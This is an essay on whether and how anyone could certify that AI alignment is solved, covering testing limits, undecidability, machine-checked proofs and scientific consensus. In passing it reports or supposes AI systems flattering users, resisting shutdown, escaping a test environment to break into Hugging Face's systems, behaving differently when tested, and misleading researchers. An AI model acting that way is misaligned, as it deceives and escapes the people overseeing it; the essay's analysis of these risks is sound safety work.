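# Who could certify that AI alignment is solved, and what happens when safety is declared too early

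## What it would mean to declare alignment solved, and who could do it

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend and does not act against human control. Alignment is also the name of the research field that tries to bring this about. The field exists because nobody writes out the behaviour of a modern AI system in advance. Developers repeat a simple adjustment to a large neural network an enormous number of times, until it does well on the tasks they set, and they only partly understand the result. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, likens the study of such systems to neuroscience because researchers can find small mechanisms inside but cannot fully describe the behaviour of the whole.

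A system that does well in training may have learned what its developers wanted, or something else that scored just as well. A chatbot might learn to flatter people because those who rated its answers liked being flattered. A system that runs code, handles money and can hide what it is doing might ignore instructions, copy itself out of the company's computers or resist being switched off. Researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, because people could no longer check its work by reading it.

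An announcement that AI alignment is solved counts as a declaration if it is public and others rely on it when they build or release more powerful AI. The certifier is the person or body that makes the declaration. For example, a company would be a certifier if its announcement persuaded a government to drop a limit on AI training, but a researcher who posted the same claim online and was ignored would not.

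### Three claims under one phrase

"Alignment is solved" can mean three quite different claims, and good evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

The most modest claim is the release claim, that a given model is safe enough to release. The natural way to support it is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. What the safety case must show depends on that use. For a customer-service chatbot, it might only need to show that the model has no access to anything it could damage. That would be a good reason to release the chatbot, but it wouldn't show whether the model is aligned.

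The method claim is bolder, holding that the techniques that made this model behave will also work on the next ones. Certifying it requires a prediction, which is hard because smarter models face situations less and less like those in their training. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Today's techniques also depend on people judging whether a model's output is good, which people may be unable to do for more capable models. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined a future model that designs a still more advanced AI in hundreds of thousands of lines of code and offers an alignment solution too complex for any human to evaluate. People could ask the model whether the solution works, but they would need to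 know whether it was answering honestly.

Success with present models is therefore weaker support for the method claim than it seems. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode", because its models are not yet really superhuman. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also shows the limits of this evidence. Researchers had the company's model Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. Claude found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. This is real progress on known failures, but Anthropic introduces the work by saying that measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to counting common failures, is "enormously challenging". Anyone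 certifying the method claim would have to measure that success.

The largest claim is that alignment is solved for superintelligence. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when four conditions hold: Safety, Benefits, Creation and Elicitation. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means that some people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they use them. Creation means that people have built superintelligent AI agents. Elicitation means that people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities, performing as well as they would if they were trying their hardest.

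People can fall short of this without disaster. In Carlsmith's terms, they *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and they *handle* it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited work such as mathematical research. He thinks people should keep both options open.

Carlsmith's definition fits the superintelligence claim but neither of the smaller ones. No safety case for an ordinary product could meet it, nor could any record of success with today's training methods, because Creation requires that the superintelligent agents already exist. Nobody can therefore have solved the problem until they have built those agents. Anyone who certifies a solution before then, when people most need the answer, can at best forecast that it will work.

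Carlsmith's definition also covers less than the word "solved" suggests. A solution in his sense need not let people safely build the most powerful AI possible, keep pace with reckless competitors, or stay secure from loss of control forever. It need not even make them safe in the near term, since one company might solve the problem while a rogue AI from elsewhere is already loose. He deliberately stops there because whoever solved this much would have safe superintelligent help with the rest. That is a reasonable goal for a research programme, but a government that relaxed on hearing "solved" would have badly misunderstood the term.

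Some people think it makes no sense to talk about "solving" alignment. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, compares alignment to marriage and to relations between states, which people maintain and renegotiate but never finish. It adds that "what we want" doesn't belong to any one group, since users, shareholders, majorities and developers want different things. One commenter replied that a system generally competent at this maintenance and negotiation would itself count as a solution. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but the objection still matters in practice. If AI systems and their surroundings keep changing, a declaration that alignment is solved should work more like a licence that expires than like a mathematical proof, and somebody has to be around to renew it.

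### Two ways to be wrong

A certifier can err by declaring alignment solved when it is not (a false declaration) or by withholding the declaration after it has been solved (needless delay).

If someone wrongly declares alignment solved, others could rely on the declaration to build more powerful AI that does not do what they intend. In the extreme case, this leads to the loss of control Carlsmith describes, which may be impossible to reverse.

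Needless delay can also be terrible, though its harms are less vivid. Each year without a safe and available superintelligence, people die of diseases it might have helped to cure. Delay can also reduce safety, because it postpones what Carlsmith calls transition benefits, the help well-directed AI could give in making the next generation of AI safe and in governing the whole process. These are the benefits he cares about most. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against dangerous AI built by others. Rivalry between states is another argument against delay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, a cautious certifier in one country may only hand the decision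 to a less cautious one in another.

Carlsmith would give up the benefits for safety if forced to choose, and it is hard to disagree when the choice is that stark, because losing a year is bad but losing control permanently leaves no chance to recover. That is a reason for a certifier to demand strong evidence before declaring alignment solved, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence should be or what to do if it never comes.

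Aschenbrenner worries about that last possibility. In 2023 he thought the most plausible plan at the leading companies was to push existing techniques as far as they would go, use AI to help people supervise smarter AI, and then use barely aligned systems to help with the remaining research. He thought this might work, but doubted that anyone would be able to tell whether it had. He guessed that, by default, the companies would end up in an ambiguous situation. They would have fixed the failures in their latest model, but every earlier round of fixes would have been followed by a stranger failure in the next model. Someone would then have to either "roll the die" on releasing superhuman AI or block a release that should go ahead, for instance to stay ahead of China.

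Aschenbrenner called alignment a solvable problem and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following twenty years at about 5%. His prediction of ambiguity was a guess, and he offered no model or data for it, but events so far have largely fit it, giving some support to both optimists and pessimists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki reports that the agents did not try to manipulate people into letting them in, but plainly overstepped other boundaries. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released that September, is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

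### The candidates and what they would need

Five kinds of certifier come up in the debate. Developers could vouch for their own systems, as they already do whenever they release one. Third-party auditors could examine a developer's models or safety procedures for a fee and certify the results. Regulators could use licensing, which would bar anyone from building or releasing a system until a public authority approved it. The scientific community could certify alignment by reaching a consensus. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 public appeal, makes such a consensus one condition for lifting the ban it calls for. An international body could certify systems on behalf of many states, perhaps by inspecting what each of them builds.

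A certifier needs the competence to judge evidence about systems unlike any that have existed before. It needs access to the models, the training records and the staff, because examining a finished product from outside reveals little about how it came to behave as it does. It also needs independence, so that it won't lose money, standing or a contract whichever answer it gives. Finally, it needs the power to stop a developer from proceeding. Without that power, it will be under pressure to find reasons to agree, and its approval will not mean much.

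No candidate obviously has all four. Developers have the competence and access, and they can stop their own work, but they are judging themselves. Their refusals also don't bind anyone else. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

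Auditors see what developers let them see. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes how Anthropic invited METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, to review its internal data and interview its staff. That access was unusually deep, but it depended on Anthropic's invitation. A regulator could have legal power but lack people who understand the systems. Scientists who reached a consensus would have no power to stop anyone, and most of them would have no access to the models that matter. An international body would have only the access and authority its member states chose to give it.

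### Where things stood at the end of November 2026

No frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) appears to have claimed publicly that it has solved alignment, and senior people at two of the leading companies have said that it is not solved. Each time developers release a model, they make the narrower claim that the model is safe enough to release.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. This is a qualified denial of the method claim, since it leaves room for further scaling at a slower pace. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further in a post that Axios quoted the same week, writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".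 He added that the company was not clearly on track to do so, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Less than a year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned". The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was about the models of 2025, not superintelligence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same distinction in an interview with Fortune. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he vouched for the current model and then said, "We have not solved alignment", adding that he believed no lab had. He also said that he gets nervous when he hears rumours of people who think they have solved it well enough to keep training because their model is "a nice guy". If the rumours are accurate, some people inside companies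 are already making a kind of private declaration that alignment is solved well enough.

These admissions deserve more weight than a claim of success from the same people would, because they invite regulation and worry customers. They are not disinterested, though. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the reverse, and to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. Some researchers outside these companies think current methods will be enough, but that disagreement does not give anyone grounds to announce that alignment is solved.

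The newest statements are consistent with this position and also address who should judge. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's account of the proposal, one reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. On that view, even a true declaration that alignment is solved would not be enough to go ahead. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and wants the test for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

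Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies with employee-like access, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and he calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. But WPXI reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. He also wants government agencies, or third parties they license, to run mandatory tests, and to block the training or release of a model when its capabilities pass a threshold and its safety has not kept up. Either company's plan would replace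 a single declaration that alignment is solved with a series of smaller ones, and somebody would still have to decide at each threshold whether the evidence was good enough.

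## Why no existing test can settle the question

No existing test can show that a powerful model is aligned, even though a pass-or-fail test is the natural evidence to ask for at each threshold. The many tests developers already run on each new model catch real faults, but testing more carefully would not do much to show that the model is aligned.

### How much a clean record proves

A model that behaves well on all n tasks in a test could still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails each task with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and putting it below one in a million takes about three million clean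 trials.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer fixes the fault, the repaired model is, strictly speaking, a new model, and the count goes back to zero.

Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on the failure. It is good enough if the failure is a chatbot being rude. But a model that carries out a billion tasks a day could fail a thousand times a day within that limit, and even one failure may be too many if the model escapes human control.

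Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because the target for the most critical software on an airliner was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if a program has run for some period without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing by testing alone that software meets the billion-hour target would therefore take about a billion hours of running without failure, or about 114,000 years.

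Ricky Butler and George Finelli came to the same view that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing many copies at once helps, but even with ten thousand copies, a billion hours of testing takes more than eleven years. They also rejected the popular alternative of having separate teams write the same program and counting on the versions not to all fail together. The reliability estimate holds only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do takes as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid. A developer who uses several AI monitors to watch one model has the same problem, since monitors with similar training may miss the same things.

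AI has one advantage over aircraft here. Testers can run short tasks by the million in software, so three million clean trials may be affordable. The assumption that the tests are a fair sample of real use is weaker. The 3/n bound applies to the failure rate under test conditions. If a fraction q of real situations is of a kind the tests never include, the failure rate in use is (1 − q) times the rate under test conditions plus q times the rate in the new situations, which the tests don't measure. For example, if one real situation in 10,000 is of the new kind and the model always fails in it, the true failure rate is at least one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the bound the tester reported, and another billion tests of the old kind would not reveal it.

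This gap is especially hard to close for alignment. Nobody can safely create a test in which an AI could really take control and get away with it, which is the situation that matters most. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could also behave differently in tests and in use, even when the tasks look the same to people.

Testing is still useful. A few thousand trials can expose a common fault, and that may be most of the evidence needed to justify releasing a model that can do little damage. Littlewood and Strigini also accepted that engineers have other evidence, such as a program's design and the record of similar products. Someone who is already very confident because of that evidence can remain so after a modest amount of testing, but the confidence then comes mainly from the other evidence. For AI, that evidence would have to be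 an understanding of how the model works, which developers have only in part.

### What undecidability rules out

A certifier who cannot observe enough behaviour could try to prove from the program itself how it will behave in every case, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 limits this approach. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. Alignment looks like such a property.

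*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof in an appendix. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input. Suppose someone had a perfect alignment checker and an aligned program, Q. To find out whether some other program, X, ever finishes, they could write a new program that runs X first and then, if X finishes, does exactly what Q does. If X finishes, the new program behaves just like Q, so it is aligned. If X never finishes, the new program hangs forever without doing anything it was meant to do, so it is not aligned. (If doing nothing counts as aligned, the same method works with a misaligned program in place of Q.) The checker's verdict would therefore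 reveal whether X finishes. Since no procedure can do that for every X, no perfect alignment checker can exist.

*The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that nobody can verify that an AI with general, human-like abilities is aligned. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude more narrowly that no single procedure can decide for every AI model whether its outputs meet a given non-trivial standard.

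Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that works for arbitrary programs, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions against reading it as a claim about each particular case. A certifier usually needs an answer about one system, and developers can design that system so that the answer is easy to find. Melo and colleagues recommend this approach. They want alignment to be guaranteed by a model's architecture instead of imposed afterwards, and they would require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. Guaranteed stopping would make checking easier, but a model can still do a lot of harm before it stops.

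Rice's theorem arguably doesn't apply to today's language models. One pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, and a model can take in only so much text at a time, so a checker could in principle try every possible input. But if the model's vocabulary has 50,000 word-pieces, the number of different inputs just 1,000 pieces long has about 4,700 digits, so trying them all is impossible in practice. Once a model has tools, a memory and no limit on how long it works, it also starts to resemble the open-ended programs that the theorem was meant to cover.

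A checker can get round the theorem if its users let it reject every program it can't prove to be aligned. It would never wrongly approve a program, but if it always gives an answer, it must also reject some aligned ones. Trustworthy approval is therefore possible despite undecidability, though it will sometimes cause needless delay. How often depends on whether developers build systems to make such proofs easier. Frontier developers currently do nearly the opposite, training an enormous network and then trying to find out what they have made. The theorem is a good argument against relying on that approach, but a much weaker one against certification in general.

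### From models people can follow to models they cannot

Even if people could establish that a present model is aligned, the method claim would hold only if the same were true of later models whose work no human can check. One model might do what people want, while another does whatever people will approve of after checking its work. The two behave identically as long as people can check the work properly. They differ only when the checking fails, for instance when a design contains a flaw that no reviewer would find. No evidence gathered before then can show a developer which of the two it has trained.

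Engineers can extrapolate from tests on a small model of a bridge to the full-sized bridge because they have a theory of how the forces change with size. As Pachocki concedes, alignment researchers have no comparable theory, so a long record of success may only mean that the hard cases have not come up yet.

The best reply is that nobody has to make the jump all at once. Each model could be only a little more capable than the last, and people could use a model they already trust to help check its successor. This may well work, but errors can build up over many steps. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others, ten steps would have only about a 60% chance, and nobody knows whether 95% is a reasonable figure. If one step failed, people would also be relying on a misaligned model to check the next one.

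### Why mathematicians could check what they did not understand

People can sometimes trust work they are unable to follow. Mathematicians did so in November 2026 with the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half.

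On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with no readable version of the argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small piece of Lean's code, called the kernel, checks the logic for gaps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it illuminating.

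The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the Lean language, endorsed the statement, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities had applied four criteria. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out these criteria on his blog eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

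They first had to be sure that the code stated the right problem. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have substituted an easier one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement the year before. Dozens of people then compiled his code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

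Human referees had struggled with much less demanding proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka recounts that a panel of twelve spent four years on it and could only say it was 99% sure. People reached a firmer verdict on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day, though no human yet understands it, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Anthropic had floated on the stock market that same week, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes, and had every reason to want people to believe the claim, but nobody had to trust the company because anybody with enough computing power could check the proof for themselves.

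Proof checkers can still go wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. A forum post, skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the supposed disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. They released a fix within an hour of receiving a report. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug would have let someone "prove" any theorem. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies too. Separate checkers are unlikely to share an accidental mistake, but someone trying to fool them can look for a different weakness in each, so it matters that two of the checkers used in November came with proofs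 of their own.

Nobody has written down the theorem that a proof of alignment would have to prove. This is a larger problem than the one Aschenbrenner worried about, an alignment solution too complex for any human to evaluate. The Riemann proof was also too complex, so complexity alone can't be what makes alignment so hard to certify. The Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line of Lean, in terms that mathematicians had agreed on long before. A comparable statement for alignment would need mathematical descriptions of the AI system and of the world in which it acts, and only the first exists. It would also have to define what people intend and what counts as acting against their control. Melo and colleagues treat finding a function that captures human values as a separate problem from checking a model against it, and solving the checking problem would still leave that function to be found.

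Someone could always write down a simpler statement and prove that instead. They might define "harm" as a high score from a second neural network trained to recognise harm, then prove that the model never produces a high score. A proof checker could confirm every step, and the model might still do terrible things that the second network fails to recognise. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* makes the general point that experts must confirm that the code states the problem correctly and that the proof has no hidden assumptions. Those checks were a small part of the work for the Riemann Hypothesis, but would be most of the work for alignment.

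Proof may still help with narrower questions. Microsoft first developed Lean to verify that software works as intended. If AI can now write proofs millions of lines long, people may be able to prove much more about the software around a model, such as the code that limits which files it can open. Such proofs would considerably strengthen some safety cases, but they would not show that the model itself is aligned.

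Someone has to use judgment to weigh the remaining evidence. Two competent researchers could see the same three million clean trials of a new model and disagree about whether to certify it. One would certify it because she thinks the tests resemble real use and expects the training method to keep working. The other doubts both and would refuse. They agree about the data, and no test now available would force either of them to change their mind. A government that asked only one of them would get a clear answer, but the answer would depend on which one it asked.

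## When a scientific consensus deserves trust

A government that doubts any single researcher's answer could ask the whole field, and allow more powerful AI only when nearly everyone in it agrees that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Asia Times. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and PauseAI's *DON'T LET AI COMPANIES GAMBLE WITH OUR FUTURE* counts more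 than 110,000 of them.

The Statement does not specify whose consensus would count. It might include everyone who studies machine learning, or only the much smaller group who work on alignment. "Broad" could mean 60% or 99%. Agreeing that something "will be done" also requires predicting how developers will behave, so a scientist who thought alignment was solved could still withhold her agreement because she distrusted the company building the AI.

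It also matters that the Statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64% favoured waiting for scientific agreement and 5% favoured unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the early arguments over the Statement, which he signed. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the White House on AI, thought that enforcing it would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain "never", but waiting for proof of safety worried him because he could not see how research would continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former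 OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that condition was there to win over people like Ball. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) objects that a ban would move the research to China, rogue states and criminals.

The defenders answered that a statement of aims need not come with a plan. Tegmark said that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says the Statement only calls for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. These are fair defences of a petition, but a law based on the Statement would have to say what ends the prohibition, just as laws against child labour eventually had to name an age. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met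 both conditions. If none has, such a law could cause needless delay for as long as it was in force.

### What agreement can show

Experts can agree for bad reasons as well as good ones. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that outsiders who cannot judge the evidence may infer from experts' agreement that a claim is true when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. They have to rule out luck, a bias that the experts share, and a decision to present a single view.

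It is hard for outsiders to tell when experts have agreed to hide their disagreements. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation as the consensus of leading geneticists. Miller draws on work by John Beatty, a historian and philosopher of biology, who found that the geneticists disagreed deeply about which doses were safe. They hid this partly because they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety, and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. AI researchers might have the same motives if they expected that open disagreement would let others take authority over the subject.

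Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is solved, and that researchers would reach a consensus that it is solved in 90% of the cases where it is. If they would also reach that consensus in 45% of the cases where it isn't, their agreement should raise her estimate only to about 18%. If they would reach it in just 1% of those cases, her estimate should rise to about 91%. The consensus looks the same from outside either way, so she needs to know something about how the researchers came to agree.

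Miller proposes three conditions, which a community can meet to varying degrees. One is social calibration, which means that the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. By contrast, delegates to a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo could sign a consensus document partly because each could read phrases such as "reproductive rights" in their own way. Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence. The experts must have several kinds of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion, and they must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. The third is social diversity, so that no single interest or background could explain why everyone agrees.

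He defends the diversity condition with a thought experiment in which population studies and chemical studies all support a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. We then learn that tobacco companies helped pay for every study. The evidence hasn't changed, but the funding now explains the agreement better than the truth of the consensus does.

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reports that another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, thinks strict methods for weighing evidence can make a consensus trustworthy without diversity, and that too much diversity gets in the way. Stegenga is surely right about some questions. A mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line doesn't need a diverse panel to confirm it, because the method leaves no room for interpretation. Who does the judging matters much more when two competent people can look at the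 same tests and disagree, as they can about alignment.

Even a diverse group can agree on something false, because people with no common interest can have separate reasons for making the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller finds several unrelated reasons why they held on to this view. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were responsible. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had patented treatments that patients took for years, and a single course of antibiotics would have replaced them. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to demonstrate the bacterial theory, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

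### A consensus that held and one that fell

The consensus that HIV causes AIDS has held despite a few dissenting scientists, while the consensus against continental drift was overturned. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea until evidence from the ocean floor persuaded them in the 1960s.

Miller's conditions separate the two cases fairly well. The evidence on HIV came from virologists, from doctors who traced infections through blood transfusions, and from trials of drugs that block the virus. The opponents of drift rightly objected that nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent. But they also had to explain away matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, often by supposing that now-sunken land bridges had once joined the continents. They were also less diverse than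 they seemed. Drift had supporters in the southern hemisphere who were better placed to judge, such as the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, who had seen the matching rocks for himself.

The historian Naomi Oreskes, who wrote a book on the American rejection of continental drift, attributes much of that rejection to local ideas about how geologists should do science. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019) she argues that scientific claims earn trust by surviving criticism from a diverse community. On her account, drift received plenty of criticism, but too many of its critics shared the same idea of good method. In an earlier essay on climate change, she listed the marks of a good theory, including successful predictions, resistance to attempts at refutation and agreement between different kinds of evidence. Miller objects that if those marks justify belief, the consensus itself adds nothing,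 since a minority view with them would be just as credible. An outsider who could check for them would also have little need to ask what the experts thought.

*What is future-proof science?* (Vickers, 2022) proposes a test that is easier for outsiders to apply. Vickers argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim that met this test has ever been overturned. The HIV consensus appears to pass. In his book on the subject, he concludes that the old view that continents don't move met neither the 95% requirement nor the diversity requirement.

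This is a strong record if it is right, but Vickers has some freedom in deciding which cases count. Later physicists overturned nineteenth-century physics in important respects, and he replies that the community then was not diverse because about 99% of physicists were men. Nobody polled geologists in 1930, so anyone estimating how many of them agreed already knows which theories survived. Many of the claims that pass are also easy, such as that the Sun is a star, and a perfect record on those gives limited support for trusting the method on a hard claim.

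Vickers's test is also meant only as a sufficient condition, so a true claim can fail it, as continental drift did for half a century. A law that kept superintelligence illegal until 95% of experts agreed would therefore protect well against a false declaration of safety, but it would let just over 5% of them block a true one indefinitely.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon is more suspicious of consensus. Miller explains that she wants scientists to divide their efforts among rival theories in proportion to each theory's success in predicting, explaining or producing things that work. She thinks consensus is justified only when one theory has all of that success, which is rare. She would therefore have wanted some geologists to keep working on continental drift in the 1930s, because it explained the fossils and rocks better than its rival did. The theory that HIV causes AIDS, by contrast, has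 no successful rival. Her advice suits a research field, which can pursue two theories at once, better than it suits a government, which must either allow a system or forbid it. Still, a government could follow her in asking whether the dissenters can explain something that the majority cannot.

Geologists can now check that the continents move by observing them with instruments, as Vickers points out in The Conversation's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*. Nobody can make a comparable observation of a superintelligence before one is built.

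### How many judges a consensus is worth

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors can cost. Suppose that n judges each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance s², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent judges has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

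m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between judges' errors is 0, a hundred judges count as a hundred independent ones. If r is 1, they count as one, because they all make the same mistake. If r is 0.3, they count as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about three.

Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.3, going from a hundred experts to a million raises m only from about 3.26 to 3.33. One newcomer whose errors were independent of everyone else's would raise m by 1, provided the others gave her opinion its proper weight.

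The same thing happens when experts vote yes or no. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting majorities. If each of 101 independent judges has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. With three such judges, the figure is only about 65%, and a large group with strongly correlated errors does roughly as well as those three. The theorem is sound, but Miller notes that it is unclear when real judges are independent enough for it to apply.

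The main weakness of any bare percentage, including Vickers's 95%, is that nearly everyone will agree both when the claim is true and the evidence is good and when they have all made the same mistake.

### Alignment researchers as judges

Nobody appears to have measured r for alignment researchers, and 0.3 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think r is well above zero. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the few companies that make them, and may own shares in those companies. Outside the companies, much of the money for AI safety research has come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Researchers inside and outside the companies mostly study language models, using similar methods.

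Alignment researchers increasingly use the same models to do their research. Anthropic's Claude has already found fixes for known alignment failures in other models. If Claude had a blind spot, or a reason to mislead people, laboratories that had no contact with one another could publish the same error. Readers would see agreement between seemingly independent teams, and knowing that the researchers had different nationalities and employers would not help them detect the problem.

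Researchers in a fast-moving field can also agree too soon. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who builds computer models of scientific communities, found that a simulated community could usually reach the truth if its members either held diverse, strong views or communicated quickly. When they did both, members with weaker convictions tended to give up their views before anyone had tested them properly, and sometimes those views were true. His models are very simple, but alignment researchers hold many strong views and share their results online within hours.

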